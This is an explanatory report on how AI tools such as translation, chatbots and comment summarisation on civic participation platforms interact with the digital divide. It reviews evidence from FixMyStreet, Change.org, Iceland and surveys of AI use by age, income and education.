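# The digital divide and AI tools in civic participation platforms

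## What do civic participation platforms do, and what is the digital divide?

A civic participation platform is a website, app or messaging service through which a public body invites residents to propose, discuss, vote, petition or comment. The digital divide is inequality in access to digital technology, in the skill to use it and in the benefits people gain from it. Some of this inequality carries over to the platforms, because residents who cannot get online, or who find a platform hard to use, are less likely to be heard. Governments and cities are adding artificial intelligence to their platforms for tasks such as translating proposals and summarising comments, and these tools could widen or narrow the divide.

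Modern civic participation platforms date from the mid-2000s, according to Stempeck's (2025) guide for the non-profit People Powered and the United Nations Development Programme. Earlier government websites had mostly published information, and the platforms' developers wanted residents to be able to respond from a computer or phone. Reykjavik has run its platform since 2011, and Madrid and Barcelona launched theirs in 2016. National governments have followed. Of the 43 that have signed up to a recommendation on open government from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 31 have built a single portal for participation, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence*.

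### What residents can do on a platform

Most activity falls under five headings, which differ in who speaks first and in how much hangs on the result.

In a consultation, a public body publishes a plan or a question and collects answers, often through a survey. In 2024 the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the federal interior ministry consulted the public online about disinformation, alongside a citizens' assembly of 120 people. The OECD reports that nearly 424,000 people took part. They cast more than 1.5 million votes but submitted only about 3,300 proposals and comments, so at most about 1% of participants wrote anything.

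Residents can start proposals themselves. On Decide Madrid, the city's platform, a proposal that won online support from 1% of registered voters (about 26,000 people) went to a public poll. Residents could vote by post, online or at a polling station, and if a majority voted in favor, the proposal went to the city council to be made law. In participatory budgeting, residents similarly suggest projects and then vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Residents can also sign petitions in support of a demand, or report problems such as potholes and broken street lamps to the council.

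Stempeck interviewed people who build and run civic participation platforms and found that surveys and polls are the most popular features. He warns hosts against limiting participation to minor issues such as potholes, and thinks few platforms by themselves give people real power. A participation gap is the difference between the people who take part and the population a decision concerns. This gap matters more in a vote that allocates a budget, where groups that don't take part can lose funding, than in a survey that officials use only to gauge opinion.

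### One comment, from the screen to the report

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* includes a 2024 consultation in the English city of Cambridge that shows the route a contribution takes. The council was writing a design code, a set of guidelines for building and street layout, for the city's northern neighbourhoods. Suppose a resident there wants a safer crossing outside her child's school.

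A resident opens a platform built by the civic technology firm Go Vocal, fills in the survey, drops a pin on a map at the school gate and types two sentences about the traffic. Officials use the first round of answers to draft five principles for better neighbourhood design, then post the draft on the platform for more comments. The platform's AI tool, Insights, analyses what residents have written and generates a report. Tools of this type label each comment by topic, group similar comments and summarise the groups, so that officials can get through a large amount of text. Practitioners call this sense-making.

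The resident sees a map and, some time later, five draft principles. She doesn't see the sorting in between, which happens on the council's side and may turn her two sentences into one item in a group of comments about streets. The council's own consultation team estimated that the tool saved about half the time staff would otherwise have spent analysing written comments. That estimate measures staff hours, not whether the summary included her point about the school gate.

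### Nine uses of AI

The OECD sorted 50 real cases from 22 countries into nine uses, one of which is sense-making. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a short version of the same research, gives the number of cases for each use.

| AI use | What it offers residents | What it offers officials | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | A way through other people's contributions | Analysis of large numbers of comments | 15 |
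| Virtual assistance | Answers to questions about how to take part | Help with setting up a process | 9 |
| Translation | Reading and writing in one's own language | Consultations in many languages | 8 |
| Facilitation | A live discussion with a fair share of speaking time | Many small groups at once | 4 |
| Simulation | A picture of a changed street or a future flood | A better-informed discussion | 3 |
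| Moderation | A discussion with less abuse and spam | Help with screening posts | 3 |
| Transcription | Spoken contributions, and documents read aloud | Written records of meetings | 3 |
| Participation architecture | A debate laid out to show where people agree | A map of opinion | 3 |
| Information development | Help with drafting a contribution | Plain-language and illustrated material | 2 |

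The best-known example of virtual assistance is Chatico, a chatbot that the city of Bogotá runs on WhatsApp and other messaging apps. Residents use it to find city services, report problems and join participatory budgeting. Stempeck writes that it raised participation by 43% compared with past efforts. Some of that gain may have come from WhatsApp rather than the AI, since the city had moved the conversation to an app that people already had on their phones. The participation gap may not have narrowed, since that depends on who the additional participants were.

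The Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU-wide consultation, relied on the European Commission's eTranslation tool to translate contributions, which people could write in any of the EU's 24 official languages. New York's platform similarly relies on Google's automatic translation.

The OECD gives each of the nine uses a public side and an internal side, so they do not divide cleanly into tools that residents encounter directly and tools that they don't. Residents directly encounter the chatbot, the translated page, the simulated street and the automated facilitator. Moderation is mostly hidden from them, as is sense-making when officials use it to read comments, which is its main use. Transcription and information development can be either, since the same kind of software helps a resident draft a comment and a press officer draft a leaflet. With participation architecture, residents see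 a map of opinion but not the calculation behind it. The distinction matters for inequality because the visible tools can attract or deter people and may require skills, while the hidden ones can affect how well a contribution is handled without its writer noticing.

The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* classes 32 of its 50 cases as pilots or one-off projects. The researchers found the cases by searching for examples, and the OECD warns that the counts do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. AI may come into wider use through shared software. More than 250 cities and organisations use Consul, the open-source program behind Decide Madrid, and a consortium is building a set of AI tools for it.

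### The three levels of the digital divide

Research on the digital divide first looked at whether people had internet access. It then moved on to their skills and use, and more recently to what they get out of being online. Scheerder, van Deursen and van Dijk call these the first, second and third levels of the divide in their research review, *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes*.

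The Cambridge resident could fall behind at any of these levels. At the first, she has no connection, or only a phone that runs out of data before the end of the month. She never sees the map, and unless the council also offers an offline channel such as a meeting or a paper form, she can't report the traffic at the school gate.

At the second level of the digital divide, a resident has a connection but weak skills. For example, she tries to complain about a crossing but gives up at the registration form or writes her complaint in the wrong box. The platform may count her as a visitor, but the council learns nothing about the crossing.

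The third level of the digital divide exists when people from some groups regularly get less out of the same online activity than people from others. For example, a resident with a good connection and the necessary skills might place a pin correctly on the map and write a clear comment asking for a crossing, but get nothing, while people in a better-off street do the same and get theirs. One such case doesn't show a divide, since councils must turn down most requests, but a regular pattern would. In *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) found that people of higher social status benefited more from internet use in general, because of what they achieved online and not how much they used it. This level is harder to see because an organiser who counts only logins and comments could report equal participation and miss unequal results.

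### What AI literacy adds

AI literacy is the ability to recognise AI, use it for one's own purposes and judge its output. It overlaps with general digital skill, but a person can have one without much of the other. Digital skill is largely the ability to operate things that behave the same way each time, such as a submit button on a form or a pin on a map, so a person who has learned them once can use them again. An AI tool can answer the same question differently on different days, and its wrong answers can sound fluent and confident.

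A resident who asks a chatbot when a consultation closes needs digital skill to use the chat window, and AI literacy to know that she should check the date against the council's own notice before relying on it. AI literacy also includes noticing that a page is machine-translated, so an odd phrase may come from the software rather than the council, and knowing that she can ask for a draft of her comment and discard the parts she doesn't want. The OECD notes that many people assume AI output is neutral and accept it without further scrutiny, and it sees the same risk among civil servants, who often lack AI literacy.

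Edmond, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusivity in AI-Enhanced Democracy*, prefer the broader term "critical digital literacy" and argue that people who understand how software shapes what they see have more say in a process that runs through it. That is a reasonable hope, but it relies heavily on residents learning new skills, and a well-designed tool should require less literacy in the first place. AI could also reduce the need for older digital skills, for example by letting someone who cannot fill in a registration form send a voice message instead.

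### Why people take part at all

Many people with fast connections and good digital skills never answer a consultation. The usual explanation in political science predates the platforms. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) traced political activity in the United States to three resources: time, money and civic skills (the ability to communicate and organise). People acquire civic skills early in life and keep developing them at work, in organisations and in churches and synagogues. Groups of different socioeconomic status (SES) have different amounts of these resources, most clearly money, which helps explain why status had long predicted participation so well. Giving time, giving money and voting each require a different mix.

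The fuller version of this account, the civic voluntarism model, adds two more factors: engagement, above all an interest in politics, and recruitment, meaning whether anyone asks a person to take part. The model applies reasonably well in other settings. Pente, Jeyam and colleagues (2024), in *Electoral participation of people with and without disabilities in urban communities*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in cities in each of Cameroon and Senegal. In both countries, people with an interest in politics were more likely to have voted. The odds of having voted were 42% lower for people with disabilities in Cameroon and 64% lower in Senegal, after allowing for differences such as age, education and wealth. Interest and resources did not account for everything, and physical and administrative barriers probably contributed.

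Under this model, the Cambridge resident's participation depends on a free half-hour, some practice at writing to officials, enough interest in local planning, and perhaps another parent mentioning the consultation at the school gate. AI could plausibly help with the writing and save her some time, and chatbot reminders do a little to prompt her. It is less clear how software would interest her in design codes.

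### The claim in three steps

The worry about AI on participation platforms rests on a chain of reasoning:

1. Participation is already unequal.
2. AI adds requirements or advantages that are themselves unequally spread.
3. Therefore the final influence of different groups diverges further.

Long-run American data support the first step. *Unequal Political Voice in the New American Gilded Age*, written by Schlozman, Brady and Verba for the US Social Science Research Council, reports that in surveys from 1960, 1967, 1990 and 2008, political activity beyond voting rose steeply from the lowest fifth by socioeconomic status to the highest. The more an act demands, the wider the difference tends to be. Turnout in presidential elections between 1952 and 2012 stayed near 90% in the top fifth and moved between 40% and just over 60% in the bottom fifth. Donations to campaigns sometimes reached nearly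 30% in the top fifth and were almost always below 5% in the bottom fifth. A written comment on a design code probably falls somewhere between a vote and a donation. However, none of these figures comes from a participation platform, and a platform open at any hour might bring in people who never go to meetings, which would make the first step weaker than these data suggest.

The OECD lists the groups at risk when a process relies on digital and AI tools alone: people without good devices or connections, people with weak digital skills, many older people, and speakers of languages that AI models handle poorly. Confident users could also gain an advantage if they can produce polished submissions in minutes. But when the city supplies the tool, residents need no subscription and sometimes hardly any skill. Automatic translation helps most those who would be shut out of a single-language consultation.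 If AI mainly substitutes for skills that few people had, it does not widen the divide and may even narrow it.

The third step can fail even if the first two hold. Officials can notice who is missing and seek them out, or adopt a hybrid design, which offers online and offline channels and counts both in the same decision. The step also fails if a consultation gives nobody any influence, because there is then no influence for AI to distribute unequally. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one person in three expected their government to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation, though the survey measured expectations, not actual influence.

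## Who took part online before AI tools arrived, and who benefited?

Public bodies ran online consultations, petitions and reporting sites for years before they added AI tools. That record helps test two steps of the argument about AI, namely whether participation is already unequal and whether unequal participation leads to unequal influence.

### Two expectations

Researchers began with two rival predictions. The mobilisation hypothesis holds that online channels bring in people who did not take part before. A resident can comment at midnight without travelling to a town hall or speaking in front of strangers, and a phone notification can prompt her to take part, as a neighbour or a political party once did. The reinforcement hypothesis, sometimes called normalisation, holds that these channels mostly serve people who were already active, because they have the connection, the skills and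 above all the interest to use them. Both can be partly right, since a platform can attract more people without attracting a wider range of people.

The internet seems to have had little overall effect on how many people take part in politics. A 2009 meta-analysis by the sociologist Shelley Boulianne, covering 38 American studies, found no sign that internet use reduced political engagement and some sign that it raised it slightly. The social mix of participants has changed even less. Men, people between about 40 and 60, and people of higher status take part most in politics generally, and online participants tend to be less representative of the population than people who use older channels. Young people are the main exception.

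Findings like these combine very different acts, from sharing a post to objecting to a bypass. Three almost identical online consultations about cycling, held in autumn 2017 by Bonn, Moers and the Cologne district of Ehrenfeld, allow a closer comparison. For five weeks, residents could mark on a map the places that needed a cycle lane, bicycle parking or action against badly parked cars. They made about 3,200 suggestions and 2,200 comments. The researchers who had designed the consultations with the three municipalities surveyed both registered users and the wider population, so they could compare participants with non-participants.

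Participants again had more resources, such as education, than non-participants. Only about a quarter of citizens had heard of the consultation in their city. Some people stayed away because they disliked taking part online, but more did so because they distrusted the process or weren't interested. In a randomised experiment, personal invitations to residents raised participation four- to sevenfold and drew in some people from under-represented groups, although only for activities that took little effort.

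These results favour the reinforcement hypothesis when a city simply opens a website, but the outcome isn't fixed, since a letter changed it. Because people could make suggestions without registering, a survey of registered users may have missed the more casual contributors.

### The participation chain

A skewed set of participants is most worrying if it leads to skewed decisions. In a DemocracySpot blog post, *The haves and the have-nots* (2022), three researchers argued that critics and supporters of online participation both tend to assume it does, and treat who participates as the main thing that determines who benefits.

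Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg (2022) tested the assumption in a World Bank paper, *The Haves and the Have Nots*. They divided the participation chain, the route from access to results, into four stages: the existing digital divide, the profile of the participants, the demands they make, and the policy that follows. Inequality can grow, shrink or change direction between any two stages.

People with internet access still have to decide to take part. Most never comment, and in the German cities most didn't know they could.

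How participation turns into demands depends on the platform's design, which determines whether people write their own proposals, sign someone else's or choose from a list. It also depends on what people want. If rich and poor parents all want a crossing outside the same school, the request will be much the same whoever submits it.

Between demands and policy comes the government. It can treat all requests alike, give priority to places with greater need, or do nothing.

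Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg combined eight earlier studies with new analysis to trace inequality along this chain in four cases: participatory budgeting in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, FixMyStreet in Britain, Iceland's crowdsourced constitution and the petition site Change.org. They concluded that the assumed links broke down in every case because of the platform's rules and the politics around it. In Rio Grande do Sul, online voters differed from offline voters, but the same types of project won. A broken link does not show that outcomes were equal, however, and the links broke at different points in the three cases below.

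### FixMyStreet: unequal reporters, even-handed repairs

FixMyStreet, which a British charity launched in 2007, lets anyone report a pothole, a broken street lamp or dumped rubbish. The user enters a postcode and describes the problem, and the site sends the report to the responsible council.

FixMyStreet users are unrepresentative of the UK population. Matthews, Parsons and colleagues (2022), in *Dog fouling and potholes*, cite a survey in which 64% of users were men, the average age was 55, and 2% came from ethnic minorities, compared with 14% of the population. Women made 28% of reports on the public site but 42% where a council had adopted FixMyStreet as its own reporting system.

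The places that reports come from are less skewed than the people who send them. Matthews and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 reports from England, Scotland and Wales between 2011 and 2015, across about 37,000 small areas. After they allowed for population, age, broadband and other factors, the number of reports rose slightly with deprivation, then fell in the most deprived areas. This pattern depended on "superusers", people who had filed more than ten reports in an area. When the researchers counted each superuser only once per area, more than a third of the reports dropped out, and the number of reports declined as deprivation rose.

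Both slopes are shallow, at around 3% for a typical step in deprivation, and the model explained little of the variation. Still, a few very persistent people made the data less unequal here, contrary to the usual fear about heavy users. A poor neighbourhood's visibility to the council may therefore depend on one or two residents, and could disappear if they move away.

Even an equal number of reports from each area would not be fair if some areas have more problems. A national survey by the charity Keep Britain Tidy found more dog fouling in deprived neighbourhoods, but FixMyStreet reports of it peaked in the middle of the deprivation scale. Requests for snow removal are a useful test because snow falls on rich and poor areas alike. In Boston, Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), cited by Matthews and colleagues, found that a 10% rise in an area's income per head went with 3% more of these requests.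 However, technology sometimes helps poorer areas. Xu and Tang (2020) found that after a hurricane in Tallahassee, Florida, a smartphone app led to faster reporting of power cuts and quicker responses in poorer neighbourhoods.

There is little evidence on whether reports led to repairs. Matthews and colleagues could not connect reports to outcomes. The only figures come from early slides by Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, also titled *The haves and the have nots*, which they labelled preliminary. Using 71,493 reports from 2012, they found that areas with more educated residents sent many more reports, but the chance that the council fixed a problem within 35 days was unrelated to an area's education or social class.

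Treating reports equally preserves the inequality in reporting. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of potholes, and residents report 100 in one and 50 in the other. A council that repairs 60% of reported potholes in each will fill 60 and 30. It has treated the reports fairly, but the second neighbourhood now has worse roads. According to the slides, the government's response likewise mostly replicated the inequality in what people asked for.

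A council can correct this by sending inspectors to find potholes that nobody has reported. Matthews and colleagues note that British councils cut such inspections under austerity, and warn that services could become more unequal if reports replace them.

mySociety (2024), the charity that runs FixMyStreet, calls national comparisons of its data "wholly unreliable" because areas differ so much in what people report. Its commercial arm, SocietyWorks, adds that each council chooses its own categories, so a pothole in one place is a "road defect" in another. Still, uneven use also appears in Brussels. KU Leuven's *The Socio-Demographic Inequality of Crowdsourced Civic Participation* covers 30,041 reports there and describes significant differences between the city's ethnically diverse districts.

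### Iceland: a draft that never became law

After its banks collapsed in 2008, Iceland began writing a new constitution. In 2011 a council of 25 citizens published successive drafts online and invited anyone to comment, including through Facebook. In a 2012 advisory referendum, about two-thirds of voters supported using the text as the basis of a new constitution. Parliament did not pass it before the 2013 election.

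Iceland is the clearest case of politics preventing participation from affecting the outcome. Some commenters may have won changes to the draft constitution's wording, but neither they nor the people who stayed away got a new constitution. This fits the conclusion that unequal participation need not produce unequal outcomes, but only because the process failed for everybody. It gives little reason to expect the same result from a process that ends in a binding decision.

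### Change.org: fewer petitions by women, more success

The evidence from Change.org is stronger because the inequality reversed there. In *Gender and Political Mobilization Online*, Mellon, Gilman and colleagues (2017) drew a random sample of 3.9 million users and inferred each person's gender from their first name. Their analysis covers 132 countries.

Women made up 57% of online petition signers overall, partly because so many users are American, but 47% in the average country. The researchers compared each country's figure with the share of women among people who sign petitions of any kind, taken from an international survey. Women's share was higher online in some countries and lower in others, so moving petitions to the internet did not consistently raise or lower it.

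Starting a petition takes more effort than signing one, and men started 56% of the petitions. Men made up a larger share of creators than of signers in all but five of the 76 countries with enough data. But women's petitions succeeded more often, 1.4% of the time compared with 1.1% for men's, and women created 52% of the successful ones.

Women's petitions succeeded more often mostly because they attracted more signatures, an average of 432 against 273 for men's. Petitions with more signatures were more likely to succeed. Once the researchers allowed for the number of signatures, the creator's gender made no significant difference, so there is no sign that decision-makers favoured women. Women signed women's petitions more often, partly because they cared about the same topics. Men also gave about 48% of their signatures to women's petitions, although women had started only 44% of all petitions,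 and the researchers could not fully explain why.

They then compared the topics of successful petitions with those of women's and men's petitions. They sorted petitions into 14 topics and scored the similarity of any two sets as 100 − ½ Σ|a − b|, where a and b are a topic's percentage share of each set and the sum covers all 14 topics. Sets with the same topic shares score 100, and sets with no topic in common score 0. For example, animals were the subject of 17% of women's petitions, 6% of men's and 15% of successful ones. Across all topics, successful petitions scored 89.6 for similarity to women's petitions and 79.2 for similarity to men's.

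A simulation by Mellon, Gilman and colleagues shows why women lost so little by starting fewer petitions. They assumed that women wrote 33% of petitions and made up 60% of signers. They also assumed that signers leaned towards petitions by their own gender and on their favourite topic, and that the most-signed petitions won. When only a few petitions succeeded, women had written close to 60% of the winners, matching their share of signers. As more succeeded, that figure fell towards 33%, their share of petition writers. On the real site only about 1.2% of petitions succeed, so signers effectively choose the winners from a huge supply.

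This mechanism helps in judging other platforms. Where thousands of proposals compete for a few places, people who only click to support a proposal can have a great deal of influence, and it matters less who writes. On a reporting site, a council can act on a large share of pothole reports without a crowd of signers choosing between them, so the people who write the reports probably have much more influence over the result.

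The success figures have limits. They rely on petition creators to declare victory, though the researchers confirmed or judged highly plausible 81% of the 296 claims they checked. Many petitions target companies rather than governments, and the site leans towards progressive causes. Only nine countries had enough successes to analyse separately. Most importantly, the data cover gender but not income or education, where the participation gap is usually widest.

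### Does unequal participation need to mean unequal outcomes?

The four cases show that inequality among participants does not always pass unchanged into policy, since Change.org is a counterexample. They do not show how often this happens, especially since Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg chose cases where the data let them trace every stage.

The Change.org result also depends on who counts as a participant. If participants are the people who start petitions, men participated more but women won more. If they are the people who sign, women were the majority and the outcomes matched their priorities, as the standard assumption predicts. The early slides took something like this second view and described Change.org as the only one of their cases that followed the assumed route. The later paper, which has a fuller analysis and is the better guide to who won, counts it among the cases that did not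 follow that route. On both readings, signers had a large say in what succeeded, so Change.org is poor evidence that groups who are absent altogether will do well.

Mark, Holec and Escher (2025), in *Socio-spatial justice through public participation*, reviewed earlier work on transport planning and found that public input sometimes changed decisions, but that the few studies of who gained usually found no benefit for disadvantaged groups. They see some hope, because a public body that runs a consultation can seek out people who are missing, and elected councils can weigh interests that nobody voiced. They attribute the poor results to the authorities in charge, who often have little interest in using those powers.

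The researchers then studied the rebuilding of the Elbchaussee, a nine-kilometre main road in Hamburg that carries around 20,000 motor vehicles a day. The new design brought modest improvements for pedestrians and cyclists, which also benefited women and other non-male groups. It fell short of what participants had hoped for, and the researchers could not trace the improvements to the public's input. Planners may have reached the same design without asking anyone. This makes it hard to judge participation by its results, because a process in which residents had no influence can still produce a fair result.

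### What exclusion costs besides the result

Mark and colleagues separate three aspects of justice in planning: who gets what, who can take part in the decision, and whose interests the planners consider. The participation chain mainly measures the first. A district can get its fair share and still have no say in the decision, or have its interests ignored. For example, inspectors might keep a poor district's roads in good repair even though nobody there ever files a report. The residents would still have had no part in deciding to spend the money on roads rather than street lighting.

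Success rates also leave out requests that people never made, because they compare only what people asked for with what they received. A petition that a discouraged resident never wrote does not count as a failure. The Change.org topic scores have the same limitation because they compare successful petitions with the petitions that users created. People who never opened the site might have cared about other topics.

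Mellon, Gilman and colleagues suggest that when members of a group succeed in public, this can make the process look more legitimate and provide role models, even if policy would have been the same without them. They expect this benefit to be smaller for a petition than for an elected office, which gives a group a lasting voice. In the German cycling consultations, participants and non-participants judged the process and its results differently, so a city that asks only participants whether a consultation was fair will misjudge how it looks to everybody else.

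The results of one round also affect who takes part in the next. Matthews and colleagues cite research on FixMyStreet showing that people whose problem the council fixed quickly were more likely to report another. They also cite work on poorer British neighbourhoods where unresponsive services led residents to ask for less, and officials then used the low demand to justify a lower standard of service. A gap can therefore grow over several consultations, even if it does no visible damage in one, because the people who got nothing stop asking.

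## Who has AI tools and the skills to use them?

Surveys find large differences between groups in internet access, AI tool use and skill with those tools, but the size of the differences depends heavily on what the survey asked.

### People who are still offline

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion do not. Use ranges from 93% in high-income countries to 32% in low-income ones. Worldwide, 82% of urban residents and 63% of rural residents use the internet.

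Cost and lack of devices probably keep more people offline than poor coverage does. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least seven in eight of those offline could in principle connect to one. But only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per head, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

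In rich countries, few people are offline, and most of them are old. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and let them answer on paper. It found that 95% had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 and over had done so. Some people who are online still find digital tasks difficult. Among disabled adults, 59% said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults.

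In the United States, 4% of adults do not use the internet, according to a 2025 survey of 5,022 people described in *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* (McClain and Bishop, 2026). Home broadband access varies widely with income, from 54% of adults in households earning under $30,000 a year to 94% of those in households earning $100,000 or more. In the poorer group, 34% have a smartphone but no home broadband, compared with 4% in the richer one. These people count as online, but a small screen makes it harder to read a long planning document or place a pin on a detailed map.

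Online-only surveys can miss people who are offline. Ofcom's *Technology Tracker 2026 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the UK communications regulator chose face-to-face interviews for this survey of technology use because they represent the offline population best. Some of the AI figures below come from online surveys and may therefore overstate use.

### How many people use generative AI

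Trindade Pereira and Dumitru report in *As AI use surges across the EU* (Euronews) that more than a third of people in the 38 OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. These are tools, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or other content on request. The OECD found gaps in use of 53.6 percentage points by age, about 21 by education, about 21 by income and only 4.2 by gender. Three-quarters of students used these tools, compared with 41.1% of people in work and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

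In 2025, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 and 63.8% of those aged 16 to 24 used AI tools, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* (2026). Young people were more likely to use the tools privately and in education. Rates of use at work were almost the same, 15.8% and 15.1%, though many young people do not yet have jobs.

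In the UK, DSIT found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, but only 8% of those aged 85 and over had. When Ofcom interviewed 7,533 adults in autumn 2025, 54% said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Among people aged 16 to 24, the figure was 79%, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026).

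The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 whether they ever use an AI chatbot, and 49% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The share fell with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. It rose with income, from 41% in lower-income families to 66% in upper-income ones.

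In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked a much broader question, whether the respondent "or anyone in your household" had used an AI tool in the last two months for any of a list of purposes. The question gave online translation and virtual assistants as examples alongside ChatGPT, according to the wording reproduced in 33n's *Inside Atlanta's AI Habits*, a post on an Atlanta data blog. About 57% of adults said yes, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, a summary of the Census data.

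| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 38 countries | 2025 | Generative AI tools | Over a third |
| Eurostat, EU, ages 16 to 74 | 2025 | Generative AI tools | 32.7% |
| Ofcom, UK | Sept–Nov 2025 | AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini | 54% |
| DSIT, UK | Nov 2025–March 2026 | Any generative AI in the last three months | 59% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | Feb 2026 | Ever using an AI chatbot | 49% |
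| US Census Bureau, from USAFacts | June 2025 | Any AI tool, by anyone in the household, in the last two months | 57% |

The Census Bureau's earlier survey has a higher figure than Pew's later one because it counts use by anyone in the household. A retired woman who has never opened a chatbot counts as a yes if her grandson lives with her and uses one for homework. This may also be why adults aged 40 to 54, many of whom have teenagers at home, reported more household use than those aged 25 to 39.

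Even Pew's narrower question doesn't count everyone who encounters AI. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the share who use a chatbot. People who never chose to adopt AI may still depend on it, and a platform that puts AI into an ordinary page reaches them too.

### Use by schooling and income

In the Census data, household use rose with education, from 29.6% among people who had not finished high school to 46.1% among those with a high school diploma, 55.8% among those with some college or an associate's degree, and 74.9% among those with a bachelor's degree. It also rose with income, from 40.2% in households earning under $25,000 to 76.7% in those earning $150,000 or more.

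Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, which surveyed people about their own use, found a smaller gap between education levels. It reported that 57% of US adults used generative AI for personal purposes, including 46% of high school graduates and 67% of people with at least a bachelor's degree. That gap is 21 points, compared with 29 points between similar groups in the Census data. In both sources, close to half of high school graduates used AI themselves or lived with someone who did, so schooling does not cleanly separate users from non-users.

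Education, income and age overlap, since graduates tend to earn more and older people on average have less schooling. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, written for the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, Ford and Ford (2026) separated the three factors with a regression on 7,209 of the Census responses. Adults with a bachelor's degree were 29 percentage points more likely to report household AI use than those with no college education. Allowing for income, age and other factors reduced the difference to about 15 points. The income gap also shrank but did not disappear, and households earning between $25,000 and $50,000 did not differ clearly from the poorest group.

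Ford and Ford conclude that the AI divide comes from differences in education and skill rather than access, noting that living in a metropolitan area, where connections are usually better, made no clear difference to use. But their survey was online, so people with no connection were unlikely to answer it. It is good evidence about people who are already online but weak evidence that access has stopped mattering. The similarity among poorer households doesn't settle the question either, because cost could be holding all of them back.

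Patterns in Europe are broadly similar. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru report that highly educated people used generative AI most in 24 of 25 EU countries, and people in the highest-income households did in 22. In Ireland, people with little formal education used it most, possibly because students, the heaviest users in every country, often don't yet have the qualifications that would place them in a more educated group.

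### How often, with which model and how well

Counts of chatbot users include both people who have tried one once and people who use one every day. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. Men and women are almost equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), but men are more likely to use them daily (27% and 20%).

Educational differences also persist among workers who already use AI. In a March 2026 survey covered in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 75% of workers with a bachelor's degree who had used AI in their jobs had done so in the previous week, compared with 59% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among all workers, 46% of those with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, a task close to what a consultation requires, compared with 25%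 of those with some college and 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. The people who would gain most from a plain summary of a 60-page plan may therefore have the least practice in asking AI for one.

The gap looks widest in a *Financial Times* and Focaldata poll of American and British workers, reported in *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026). More than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. High earners more often have desk jobs where AI is useful and the employer supplies it, so some of this gap reflects people's jobs rather than their willingness or ability to use AI in private life.

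The AI products people use also vary with household income. Epoch AI, a research group, asked Americans in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. Among Claude users, 80% lived in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 37% of Meta AI users and about half of all adults, according to figures quoted in beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income*. For most other large providers, the share was between 56% and 64%.

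This is only a rough guide to who has the stronger models. We can't tell from the brand whether someone pays or which version they use, and only 6% of adults in Pew's survey use Claude, so its percentage is based on a small group. Someone in a poor household may also use a strong model for free. If the city supplies the tool, everyone using it gets the same model, though richer residents can still bring a draft written with a better one.

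Even with access to the same model, people would still write their requests differently. Bassignana, Curry and Hovy (2025), whose work Ford and Ford summarise, surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States and Britain and collected 6,482 real prompts that people had typed to chatbots. People of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more often, and more for writing, coding and data analysis. People of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. Higher-status users also wrote shorter, more abstract prompts.

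Ford and Ford take this to mean that lower-status users get less value from AI. That may be true, especially for work, but longer and more concrete prompts are not obviously worse. "My daughter crosses Mill Road at half past eight and the cars don't stop" gives a drafting tool more detail than "write a comment on road safety". To show that prompt style matters, researchers would need to compare the quality of the answers.

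### What tests of AI literacy show

Many surveys ask people to rate their own skill. In February 2026, 37% of American chatbot users said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, 46% were somewhat confident and 16% had little or no confidence, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Among all adults, 6% of those aged 65 and over were at least very confident, compared with about three in ten of those under 30, partly because most older adults don't use chatbots. Among chatbot users in these age groups, the figures were about a quarter and just under half.

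People's confidence in their AI skills is a poor measure of those skills, since people who know little may not realise what they are missing. Tests can separately measure how well people recognise, use or judge AI.

Recognition is the easiest to test. Wang, Zhou and Liu (2026), also cited by Ford and Ford, used 2022 Pew data on whether 10,087 American adults could identify AI in everyday applications. More educated and richer people did better, and older people did worse. Ford and Ford trust the direction of these results but not their size, because the analysis treated ordered categories such as income bands as continuous quantities. The data are also old for this subject. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the test mostly measured awareness of AI in things like product recommendations and spam filters, not skill with a chatbot.

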